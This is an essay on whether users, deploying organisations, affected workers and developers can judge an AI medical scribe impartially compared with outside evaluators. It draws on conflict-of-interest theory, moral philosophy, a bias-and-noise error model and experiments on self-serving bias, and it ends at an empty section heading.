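# Whether users, staff, affected workers and developers can judge an AI system impartially, compared with outside evaluators

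## The parties to an AI deployment and what impartial judgement requires

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it works, what harm it does and whether it leaves the people around it better off. Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result, which means they could gain or lose money, work, reputation or self-image because of it. Companies test the models they sell and publish the scores. Organisations that buy an AI tool report on how well it worked, and their employees fill in surveys about it. Anyone with a stake is a party to the deployment, and an outside evaluator is a person or body that assesses the system without being a party. Parties know things about the system that an outsider would need months to learn. It is an open question how far a stake distorts judgement, and whether outsiders judge better even after accounting for what they cannot see.

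### One deployment and its parties

An AI scribe is software that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician checks and signs. Hawaii Pacific Health, a medical group with four hospitals and 70 clinics, tried a scribe made by Abridge from December 2024 to February 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) studied the 79 clinicians who completed the pilot and the more than 25,000 notes it produced.

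Abridge, the developer, sees more of the software itself than the other parties do. It keeps recordings and transcripts on its servers for 30 days, and it supplied the study's figures on who used the scribe and how often. Abridge wants a favourable evaluation because it sells the software, but a result that appeals to a hospital can worry an insurer. For example, HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reports that one scribe vendor advertises about $13,000 a year per clinician in recovered revenue, meaning charges that clinics had been failing to bill.

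The medical group is the deploying organisation. It holds the record system's time logs, the bills and the patient surveys, and no other party has all three. Managers who chose the tool and trained staff on it look better if it works, and their organisation receives the income from any extra billing. But they have one reason to be strict, because the licence fee is wasted if the scribe saves nothing.

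Clinicians who use an AI scribe were in the room, so they can compare its note with what the patient said. Their stake is mostly the time they save. A geriatrician interviewed by Glauser in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* gets home 30 minutes earlier with his scribe. Saving time inclines clinicians to praise the scribe, but they are also responsible for the notes they sign, which inclines them to be critical. It isn't obvious in advance which influence is stronger.

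Patients can tell whether the doctor is looking at them or at a screen. They have a stake in their treatment, their privacy and what they pay. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that patients may not always know they are being recorded and may bear part of any rise in costs. Their judgement could therefore be biased for or against the system. Medical coders, who turn the finished note into the standard codes on an insurance claim, are well placed to notice when a note doesn't support a code. But they have a clearer reason to be hostile, since according to GAO, newer tools could make them faster or replace them entirely. GAO also reports one developer's claim that its coding software cut a five-hospital system's annual costs by more than $1 million, and much of that was presumably coders' pay.

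Insurers are also a party because they pay the bills, although they work outside the hospital and don't use the AI scribe. They see claims from across the country but not the conversations behind them. A finding that scribes inflate bills would help insurers pay less.

### Conflict of interest, impartiality and independence

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson set out an influential account of conflict of interest in medicine in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) and restated it in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009). A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe creates a substantial risk that a secondary interest, typically money, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as patients' welfare or sound research. Secondary interests also include advancement, recognition and favours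 to friends. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count, and Thompson doesn't claim that it corrupts more than other interests do.

On this account, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draws on Thompson's work, treats finding a conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person in it. For example, some of the Hawaii study's authors work for the medical group that ran the pilot, which is a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard. They still reported that the fall in burnout was not statistically significant, and that the time savings in the logs were far smaller than those clinicians described.

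Conflicts also come in degrees. According to Thompson, the risk of undue influence grows with the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the judge's discretion. Discretion matters a good deal in AI evaluation, because a clinician's stake can easily influence a one-to-five rating of a note's accuracy but can hardly affect a time log. The seriousness of a conflict depends on the harm that could follow and on whether anyone without a conflict reviews the decision.

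A judge with a stake does not always have to withdraw. Thompson allows that the discoverer and patent holder of a new treatment may have to help design its trial, because nobody else could make the results scientifically valid. Harvard's Ash Center describes a case that Thompson and his co-author Fung regard as overreach, in which an economist could not work on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, had student debt.

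People often confuse impartiality, accuracy and independence. A judgement is impartial if the judge's own stake did not shift it. This is a less demanding standard than the ideal observer some philosophers imagine, who has no stake in anything. A judgement is accurate if it fits the facts. An evaluator is independent if it has no ties through which a party could reward, punish or direct it. The bodies that write standards for testing and certification also distinguish impartiality from independence. ISO (2020) added separate entries for "impartiality" and "independence" to its vocabulary, which also sorts assessments into first-, second- and third-party types. NIST's *Impartiality*, a lexicon entry from the US standards institute, reproduces a definition for laboratories that drops independence from an older list of related words. A laboratory can belong to the company whose products it tests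 and still be impartial, if it has resolved the conflict of interest well enough.

In practice, a party can have some of these properties and lack others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribe vendors and found that all of them had produced errors in test notes. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information. The auditor does not sell scribes. Henry Li, an emergency physician, objected in an interview with Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that doctors have to review each draft before relying on it. Li helped build a scribe, so he has a stake, but that has no bearing on when the tests were done. The independent audit seems accurate about drafts from 2024, but it does not show how many errors reach patients' files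 now.

### Access, bias, noise and blinding

Access means what an evaluator is allowed to see, such as the public product, unreleased models, internal data and staff. According to *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a review of AI accountability by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, an organisation assessing itself benefits from its access to the relevant material but may also be more forgiving than an outsider.

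Ontario's purchasing agency gave up much of the access it could have had to the AI scribes it was evaluating. It sent each vendor two simulated consultations, and the vendors ran them offline and returned the notes with a signed assurance that nobody had edited them. For several security requirements, the agency relied mainly on the vendors' self-reports. *If AI scribes were the test run*, written for Healthy Debate by doctors who use scribes, argues that this reliance was the audit's most significant finding, rather than the errors in the notes. This reading moves the blame from the tool the doctors use to the agency that approved it. The audit supports it well, since it found that the agency had given 4% of the marks to the accuracy of the notes and 30% to a presence in Ontario.

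Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is scatter that averages out over many judges. Suppose clinicians guess how many minutes an AI scribe saves them, and each guess is typically off by 20 minutes, some too high and some too low. If the errors are unrelated, the average of 100 guesses will typically be off by about two minutes, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. If instead every clinician guesses 20 minutes too high, the average will be 20 minutes too high however many clinicians are surveyed. A larger survey therefore reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce the bias produced by a stake that all the respondents share.

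Blinding instead hides from judges the fact that would let their stake influence them. The clinicians in Hawaii could hardly be blinded, since each checked notes that they knew the scribe had drafted from their own consultations. A blinded version would give a second physician the recording and a note, without revealing whether a person or a machine wrote the note.

### Three questions for a judge

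The question "Is the scribe any good?" can be about at least three things: whether you like the output, whether it is correct, and whether its effect is good for everyone concerned.

Users are the authority on how demanding they find their work. Harvey and colleagues asked clinicians how mentally demanding it was to write notes, on a scale from 0 to 20, and the average fell from 12.3 to 6.6. An evaluator can't use logs or audits to overrule someone who finds the work less tiring. People may still not answer with complete candour, though, and these surveys were not anonymous.

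Correctness is different, because the clinicians could count only the errors they noticed. They rated 494 notes and gave 86.6% of them one of the top two marks for accuracy, but they were comparing each note with their memory of the visit. The geriatrician in Glauser's article had caught his scribe writing Iraq for Iran, and recording a patient who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker. A short list of such errors could mean that the scribe made few mistakes or that the reader missed many.

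The third question covers the patient's health, the insurer's bill and the coder's job, which is far more than any one user can see. Clinicians and patients differed even on whether clinicians were paying more attention. Clinicians' average rating of their own undivided attention to patients rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Among patients of the heavier users, the share who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't refute the clinicians, since a score above 92% has little room to rise, but their impression can't replace the patients' own.

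### When a gap counts as evidence of bias

Conflict-of-interest rules are designed to apply whether or not a particular person was swayed. Thompson's reason is that outsiders usually cannot establish a person's motives, and people are not always aware of their own. Two good ways to find out how much stakes distort judgements of AI, without having to establish motives, are to compare a party's judgement with a measurement of the same thing or with the judgement of someone who differs only in stake.

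The Hawaii pilot offers a comparison of the first kind. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians reported spending eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours; afterwards, six did. But the record system's logs showed after-hours work falling by 3.6 minutes a day, a drop that could be due to chance. The Becker's article *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five institutions that also found no significant cut in after-hours time, so the result from the Hawaii logs is probably not a one-off.

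Wishful reporting by people who like their scribe may not explain the whole gap between the survey and the logs. Harvey and colleagues point out that the survey covered all 79 clinicians, while the logs covered only the 45 heavier users, who had the scribe draft at least 60% of their notes. The two sources also defined after-hours work differently. On weekdays the logs counted only work before 7 am or after 5:30 pm, while the survey asked about time outside clinic hours. A doctor whose clinic closes at 4 pm and who writes notes until 5:30 pm would report 90 minutes, and the log would record none. The comparison is good evidence that self-reported hours are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the clinicians' stake in the scribe made them unreliable.

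Comparisons of the second kind are harder to find in practice. The cleanest would assign the stake at random and hold everything else fixed. Real disputes rarely come close, even when the two sides have opposite interests, and the American dispute over AI scribes and hospital bills shows why. In *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, ties about $2.3 billion in spending to AI-enabled coding. It relied on Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics firm owned by the association and some of its members (BenefitsPRO, 2026). The analysts found a sharp rise in maternity patients coded with a serious form of anaemia, many of whom never received the treatment it typically requires. The American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated and answers that hospital patients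 are sicker than they used to be (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Each association's verdict suits its own interests, but the two also rely on different evidence, and both sets of evidence have gaps. Blue Health Intelligence's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* links the trend to AI because the trend matches vendors' announcements and hospitals' survey answers, but that doesn't show that the hospitals with scribes were the ones whose bills rose. AHA cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. Hospitals' diagnosis codes feed into that index, so heavier coding would raise it even if the patients had not changed.

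People's stakes may also affect what they say more than what they think. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, health plans and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity, roughly the number and severity of the diagnoses and services billed. This is one person's account of private conversations. If it is right, a tally of published positions would overstate how much these groups' judgements differ.

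Differences in access to information can alone lead to different judgements. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recalls that the ratings project AI Lab Watch initially marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and that some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. The staff had a stake in their employer's reputation, but they also knew things the raters did not. Differences in expertise can have the same effect. The Ontario auditors relied on comments from medical evaluators, who could recognise errors in the notes.

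An insurer and a hospital could agree on how much billing rose after the hospital adopted scribes and still disagree about whether the earlier, lower bills were the correct ones. An analysis by the data firm Trilliant Health found more high-intensity billing at six health systems that had adopted scribes, but Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* notes that this may reflect more accurate documentation rather than deliberate overbilling. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are now studying how scribes change visits, billing and spending. Whether the added codes are justified depends on what the doctor and patient said to each other, so a coder who doesn't know whether a scribe was used could settle many cases from recordings of the visits, though GAO notes that some of these tools may not keep the recordings.

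## Philosophical arguments about judging one's own case

Lawyers and philosophers were debating whether people can judge matters in which they have a stake long before AI systems existed. Some hold that such people should let others decide. Others answer that people who live under an arrangement notice things about it that its managers and outside observers miss. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly worried about different sources of error.

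### The rule against judging one's own cause

An imperial decree of 376 AD stated the Roman law principle that nobody may decide their own case. The English jurist Edward Coke gave it the form that lawyers still quote, *nemo iudex in causa sua*. In a famous case in 1852, the House of Lords set aside a ruling that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had made for a canal company against a landowner named Dimes, because Cottenham owned shares in the company. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

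English courts later extended the rule to the appearance of bias. In 1923 magistrates in Sussex convicted a motorcyclist, McCarthy, of dangerous driving. Their clerk belonged to a firm of solicitors acting against McCarthy in a civil claim over the same accident. The High Court quashed the conviction even though the magistrates swore that they hadn't consulted the clerk.

In *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986), the US Supreme Court limited the rule against judging one's own case. It held that an Alabama judge who voted against an insurer in a close decision should have stood aside, because he was suing insurers himself over similar complaints. But it refused to disqualify his colleagues, who stood to gain from one of his lawsuits only as other state employees did. Their stake was slight, and a rule broad enough to exclude them might have excluded every judge in the state. Evaluators of AI may soon be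 in the colleagues' position, since competent people who don't use an AI system at work are getting harder to find.

Like conflict-of-interest rules in medicine, the legal rule applies even without proof that a stake swayed anyone. Courts can be this strict because a judge is easy to replace with another who knows the law as well and can hear the same evidence. Replacement is much harder outside a courtroom. The clinicians in the Hawaii scribe pilot, for example, had been in the room with the patient, and any substitute would have lacked that first-hand knowledge of the visit.

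The rule also lets parties give evidence in their own case, though they can't decide it. English common law once barred parties to a civil case from testifying because their interest was thought to make them unreliable, but Parliament ended that ban in 1851. Since then, courts have heard from the parties, who know most about the dispute, and left the decision to people with nothing to gain from it.

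### Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) compares the way a stake distorts judgement to visual perspective. The woods and distant mountains Smith saw from his desk seemed only to fill his small window, and he could compare the mountains with his room only by imagining himself equally far from both. Similarly, a small gain of our own looks larger than a stranger's greatest concern. Smith argues that to compare the two fairly, we have to see them as a third person with no connection to either side would. He calls this person the impartial spectator. He gives the example of a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man sleeps soundly that night, but he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger in the morning.

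The political theorist Michael Frazer argues in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality* (2016) that Smith's impartial spectators are usually real people, although many readers treat the spectator as purely imaginary. Anyone watching a dispute in which they have no stake and no favourite is impartial without effort, and deserves no credit for it. Frazer calls this natural impartiality. A party to the dispute can only have artificial impartiality, which means imagining how the dispute would look to someone else.

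Frazer doesn't think being a spectator is enough to make someone impartial. Parents watching their child fight another child aren't injured themselves, but they are notoriously bad referees. Spectators can, however, use aids that parties can't. An orchestra can audition players behind a curtain, and a journal can hide an author's name from reviewers, but a party always knows which side is hers. Frazer also argues that parties come closest to natural impartiality when their interests barely conflict, which is when they need it least, whereas a spectator can stay impartial even in a fierce conflict.

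The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a far more demanding judge than Adam Smith's impartial spectator in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). He argued that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no interest in the outcome, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Nir Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, notes that Firth thought any plausible description of the observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe prefers Smith's spectator as a standard because people can construct it from their ordinary experience of judging others and being judged.

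One objection to Firth is that a standard nobody can meet is useless. Jason Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that the theory explains what makes a judgement correct, and that we needn't pretend to be ideal observers to judge correctly. We can predict how a bat will react without having sonar, and a decent, well-informed person can often predict what an ideal observer would approve of. This seems to me a good defence of the theory, but the practical difficulty remains, since someone still has to be well informed and free of the relevant interest.

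Real judges rarely have both close knowledge of a system and no stake in it, because people tend to acquire the two together. A clinician learns how an AI scribe behaves by using it every day for months, and by then she relies on the minutes it saves. The developer's engineers know the software because they are paid to build it. Ontario's auditors had no stake in the scribes they examined, but the test notes came from two simulated consultations per vendor. Recordings and logs can give outsiders some of an insider's knowledge, but they are less useful for learning, for example, which errors a tired doctor will miss at the end of a shift.

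Smith argues that if we judged conduct by a special moral sense, we would judge ourselves more accurately than we judge others, because we know our own motives better. He thinks we plainly judge ourselves less accurately, because our stake in the outcome more than cancels that advantage.

### Standpoint theory

In *Situated Knowledges*, the theorist of science Donna Haraway (1988) attacks the pretence of seeing everything from no particular place, which she calls the "god trick". She argues that every observer has a position and particular instruments, and that observers who conceal their position can't be held to account for what they can't see from it. She objects just as strongly to relativism, which treats all positions as equally good. She thinks there is good reason to trust the view of people who are subject to power, because they tend to know how the powerful avoid noticing things.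 But she warns against romanticising that view. Seeing from such a position takes skill, and the results need the same critical examination as anyone else's.

Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science, based advice about research methods on a similar idea in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). Scientists who check one another's work catch the assumptions on which they differ, but tend to miss those that everyone in the field shares, because nobody thinks to test them. Harding's remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is to start research from the lives of people whom institutions neglect or burden, and to examine researchers' own assumptions as critically as what they study.

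Suppose a hospital pilots an AI scribe and judges it by the minutes clinicians spend on each note. The measure seems natural to managers, clinicians and the vendor because they all care about those minutes. A medical coder finds that the new notes are longer and vaguer, and she now spends her afternoons sending queries back to doctors. Some of the time saved on notes has become extra work for her, which nobody running the pilot had a reason to check.

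The claim is that people subject to a system are better placed than those who run it to discover certain facts about it, chiefly how it treats them, but only if they compare experiences, find words for what they have in common and test explanations. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) shows why this work matters through the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she couldn't name what had happened and gave personal reasons for leaving, and her application failed. She later met other women who had all had similar experiences, and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment". This gave them a concept they had lacked, which let other people recognise what had happened to them.

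The main objection is that standpoint theorists seem to need the neutral judge they reject. If every view is partial, their preference for the view from below is partial too, and it is unclear who could confirm that a group has achieved its standpoint and not just become more aggrieved. The philosopher Louise Antony called this problem the bias paradox. Affected people also disagree with each other. The coder and the clinician work under the same management, but the scribe helps one and burdens the other. Haraway accepts that there is no single feminist standpoint and that nobody can occupy every subordinate position at once.

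Much of the objection no longer applies if the advantage lies in discovering facts rather than certifying them. Harding's advice is about where to begin an inquiry, and it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the first answer. Once the coder reports that queries have risen, anyone with the query log can check, whatever their standpoint. Workers who audit the systems that manage them apply the same idea. The reply is weaker for claims that others can't check so easily, such as how it feels to have software monitor every call.

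### Sen on position and impartiality

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in "Positional Objectivity" (1993) that a judgement can depend on the observer's position and still be checked by others. For example, the sun and the moon look about the same size from Earth. Sen calls this observation positionally objective because anyone standing in the same place would report it. It can still mislead, because a person who knows no astronomy may conclude that the two bodies really are the same size. People can correct such errors by combining observations from different positions.

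Sen applies the idea to surveys of health. People in the Indian state of Kerala lived much longer than people in poorer states, yet they reported more illness. He attributes this to better schooling and more medical care, which had made them more aware of conditions that doctors could treat. People elsewhere with the same schooling and clinics would probably have answered similarly, so the answers weren't arbitrary. But ranking the states by self-reported illness would have put them in the wrong order. Surveys of AI users could go wrong in the same way if the hospital that best trains its clinicians to spot an AI scribe's mistakes also reports the most.

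This suggests testing a party's judgement by putting someone else in the same position and seeing whether the judgement changes. The test works only if we define the position carefully. If it includes a clinician's hope of getting home early, then wishful ratings become positionally objective, because any clinician with the same hope would give them. The second judge therefore has to differ from the first only in their stake in the outcome.

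In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) Sen also distinguishes closed from open impartiality. Under closed impartiality, only a group's own members judge its arrangements. His main example is John Rawls's original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. This stops members from favouring themselves over other members, but it can't remove a prejudice they all share. Open impartiality brings in outsiders as well. Sen borrows Smith's example of ancient Athens, where abandoning unwanted infants was so familiar that even Plato and Aristotle accepted it. Ben-Moshe makes a similar point about slaveholders, who could weigh the interests of "all concerned" quite fairly while counting only other slaveholders among them.

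A hospital committee on AI scribes could have the same weakness. Clinicians, managers and IT staff might each set aside their own department's interests and still agree that higher billing is a benefit, because they all work for the organisation that receives the money. An insurer or a patient would dispute that. Sen gives two separate reasons for hearing from someone: the decision affects their interests, or they can teach the group something. Both reasons apply to patients, but only the second applies to an outside evaluator, so a hospital has little reason to consult one who can't teach it anything useful.

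### How far imagination takes a party

Parties can also try to judge their own case as an impartial spectator would, and they can probably make some progress. This would cost far less than hiring an outside evaluator. *Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (*Econ Journal Watch*, 2016) treats impartiality as a virtue that people learn by degrees. They never finish learning it, but those who have learned some impartiality are still more impartial than those who haven't tried.

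Smith was fairly pessimistic. Before we act, he says, strong feeling allows us only glimpses of how the matter looks to others. Afterwards we are calmer, but thinking ill of ourselves is so unpleasant that we often ignore whatever would count against us. Our views are therefore most partial when impartiality matters most. A manager deciding whether to renew the contract for a tool she chose last year has both problems, since she wants the tool to work and doesn't want to have been wrong.

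In the landscape comparison, Smith could correct for the apparent size of the mountains because he already knew roughly how big mountains are. A clinician who suspects that she overrates her scribe doesn't know whether to take off two points or twenty, and she could easily overcorrect. She may also have biases she doesn't suspect. Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's argument that other people can often notice a prejudice that its owner can't, which is why Friedman puts dialogue ahead of solitary reflection.

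Smith's remedies also rely on other people. He thinks we often need a real observer to make us judge ourselves as the imagined spectator would, and that friends are too indulgent to serve. He advises successful people to avoid flatterers who hope to profit from their success and to spend time with people who don't depend on them. He also recommends general rules, which we form in calm moments by watching how others behave. A furious man may feel that killing his enemy would be fair, but he holds back because he long ago accepted a rule against revenge. A hospital could apply this remedy by writing down, before a pilot begins, which results would lead it to cancel the contract.

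Frazer suspects that parties would do better to ask a real spectator than to imagine one. He cites a speed-dating study by Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in which students predicted their enjoyment of a date more accurately from another student's reaction than from a detailed profile. That study tested predictions of one's own feelings, and Frazer says he knows of no direct test for impartial judgement. Psychologists have, however, run experiments on self-distancing, a related exercise in which people view their own situation as an onlooker would. Frazer also notes that each party gains by passing off an ally as neutral, so the choice of a real spectator can be as partial as the party's own verdict would have been.

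### An error model

Statistics offers a way to compare a knowledgeable judge who has a stake with an ignorant judge who has none. Suppose an AI scribe deserves some true score out of 100, and judges try to estimate it. Each judge's error is the sum of bias and noise. If we square that sum and take its average, the term that multiplies bias by noise disappears, because noise averages zero. What remains is:

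expected squared error = bias² + variance

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely the scores scatter. Averaging the scores of independent judges divides the variance by the number of judges but does not reduce any bias they share, as with the clinicians' guesses about how many minutes they save.

In an invented example, insiders know the scribe well but like it too much, so they have a bias of 15 points and a standard deviation of 10. Outsiders have no bias, but they know less and scatter more, with a standard deviation of 20. One insider has an expected squared error of 225 + 100 = 325, and one outsider has 0 + 400 = 400. Anyone who can consult only one person should therefore ask the insider, in spite of the stake. Larger panels reverse the result:

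| Judges on each panel | Insiders' expected squared error | Outsiders' expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 400 |
| 2 | 275 | 200 |
| 10 | 235 | 40 |
| 100 | 226 | 4 |

Ten outsiders are typically off by about 6 points, and ten insiders by about 15. Two outsiders, with a mean squared error of 200, do better than any number of insiders, whose mean squared error can never fall below 225.

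The outsiders' advantage depends on their not sharing a bias. If ten outsiders share a bias of 14 points, their expected squared error is 196 + 40 = 236, slightly worse than the insiders'. This could happen if they all test the public version of a product and miss a fault that appears only in the hospital's own setup. Harding describes the same danger when a whole field shares an assumption. Sharing a sample can also increase the outsiders' error. If half of each outsider's variance came from using the same set of recordings, averaging would shrink only the other half, and ten outsiders would have an expected squared error of 200 + 20 = 220.

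Insiders can also do much better than the table suggests if their stakes bias them in opposite directions. If five clinicians overrate the scribe by 15 points and five coders underrate it by 15, all with a standard deviation of 10, the biases cancel and the expected squared error of the average is only 10, against 40 for ten outsiders. Even if the coders underrate the scribe by only five points, the panel's bias is five and its expected squared error is 35, still below the outsiders' 40. But a hospital that surveys only the scribe's users gets no cancellation.

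The model applies only where there is a true score, so it doesn't apply to whether a clinician finds her work less tiring. Where it does apply, the result depends heavily on the size of the insiders' bias. If that bias were five points instead of 15, ten insiders would have an expected squared error of 35 and would be slightly more accurate than ten unbiased outsiders. The two groups would be equally accurate at a bias of about 5.5 points, and only measurement can show whether the bias of a real group of users or staff is above or below that.

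## Experiments on stakes and judgement in law, auditing and advice

In real disputes, the effect of having a stake can rarely be separated from other influences. Experimenters can isolate it by assigning stakes at random and giving everyone the same evidence. If the two sides' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must be bias. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments on lawsuits, company valuations and expert opinions. The bias they find is often large, and the people who show it mostly seem to believe what they say.

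### Plaintiffs and defendants

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew that they had the same information. Each wrote down what they thought a neutral third party would call a fair settlement and guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and both paid legal fees for delay. If they did not settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and both paid higher fees.

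Half of the 94 pairs learned their roles before they read the file, and the others learned theirs after reading it and making both judgements. Everyone had a role and money at stake when the bargaining began, so the groups differed only in whether they knew their roles while reading and judging. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclist's guess at the award exceeded the driver's by about $18,600 on average, and 28% failed to settle. Among the other pairs, 6% failed to settle and the gap was about $6,900, which can only be chance because nobody had a role yet when they guessed.

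Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, linked the size of bargainers' biases to the length of the strikes in a bargaining game. But the strikes might have lasted longer because stubborn people both hold biased views and refuse to settle, not because of the bias itself. The lawsuit experiment ruled out this explanation by varying the order, so that chance decided who read the file as a partisan. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate you have already made.

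*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Asked which other districts were comparable to their own, union representatives tended to name better-paid districts than board representatives did. Autor points out that such answers may be tactical. That objection is weaker for the guesses about the judge, because accurate guesses earned the bonus. Autor also questions the laboratory work because the bargainers were inexperienced, played for a few dollars and may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Students who played lawyers in a later personal-injury simulation showed the same bias, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't answer those doubts.

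### Auditors and agents

Professionals have training and a reputation to protect, so they might resist bias better. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms five ambiguous accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

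The eight-point difference is modest, but the client was imaginary and the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The same researchers then ran an experiment with real money. They put 112 members of the public, rather than auditors, into groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same packet about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients openly, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. The researchers asked them to be as impartial as they could in this estimate. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned $3 if their private estimate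 was within $3 million of that figure. Sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

Some of these agents earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's result, and some hoped for further business from the client. The form of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. In a third experiment, every agent had a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The private estimates again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client seemed less biased than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Each experiment had only 56 agents in six conditions, too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay or acquaintance. The evidence is much clearer that acting for one side was enough to bias agents, even when they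 gained nothing from the bias.

One could object that $3 is a weak incentive, or that agents who had just taken a public position wanted to appear consistent. Moore and colleagues accept that the second is possible, but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly.

These figures also fit the error model of bias and noise. If we take the professors' $14 million as the true value, sellers' agents had a bias of $3.6 million and a standard deviation of $7.4 million, so noise made up about four-fifths of a single agent's expected squared error. If we averaged ten such agents, bias would make up about 70% of it. Averaging both sides' estimates would remove most of the bias, since the midpoint between the two groups' averages is $13.7 million, and $13.9 million in the third experiment. The midpoint is this accurate partly because the two biases happened to be about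 the same size.

Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect among professionals who thought they were working on real cases. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk posed by the same offenders. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, and the difference was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement. That larger difference fits Dennis Thompson's account of conflicts of interest, which treats discretion as a source of risk.

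### Why people miss their own bias

The agents in the E-Settle experiments knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated by how much. In the first experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private estimates by $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. Agents could also bet on their own accuracy. In the second experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

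Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this kind of error the bias blind spot in a 2002 paper of that name. Their participants rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. In another of their studies, people who had rated themselves better than their peers read about the tendency to do so, then judged whether their own ratings had been accurate. About 63% said yes, and another 13% said they had been too modest.

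The usual explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by introspection. A clinician who asks herself why she likes her AI scribe will think of the notes it got right and the evenings it saved her, and these are real reasons. But she can't observe how her wish to keep the scribe affected which notes she remembers. She can't see a colleague's thoughts, so she judges him by what he says and what he stands to gain. Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001) found the same pattern when they asked trainee doctors about gifts and promotions from drug companies. Of these doctors, 61% said these didn't affect their own prescribing, but only 16% believed this of other physicians.

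Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated the blind spot in three preregistered experiments with 969 participants. They repeated two of the original studies and again found a large gap between how people rated themselves and others. Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the blind spot. Richard West and colleagues (2012) found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger one.

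Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" to explain how professionals become compromised without noticing. If they are right, a judge's sincerity is poor evidence of impartiality, and threats of punishment will have limited effect, since people can't easily correct a bias they don't know they have. Moore and colleagues also make the stronger claim that biased judgement is typically unintended. Their experiments support this for settings where honesty is rewarded and nobody is watching. The experiments don't show how much of the distortion in real audits is unintended, because real auditors have reasons to lie that the experiments left out.

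### Counter-arguments, distance and disclosure

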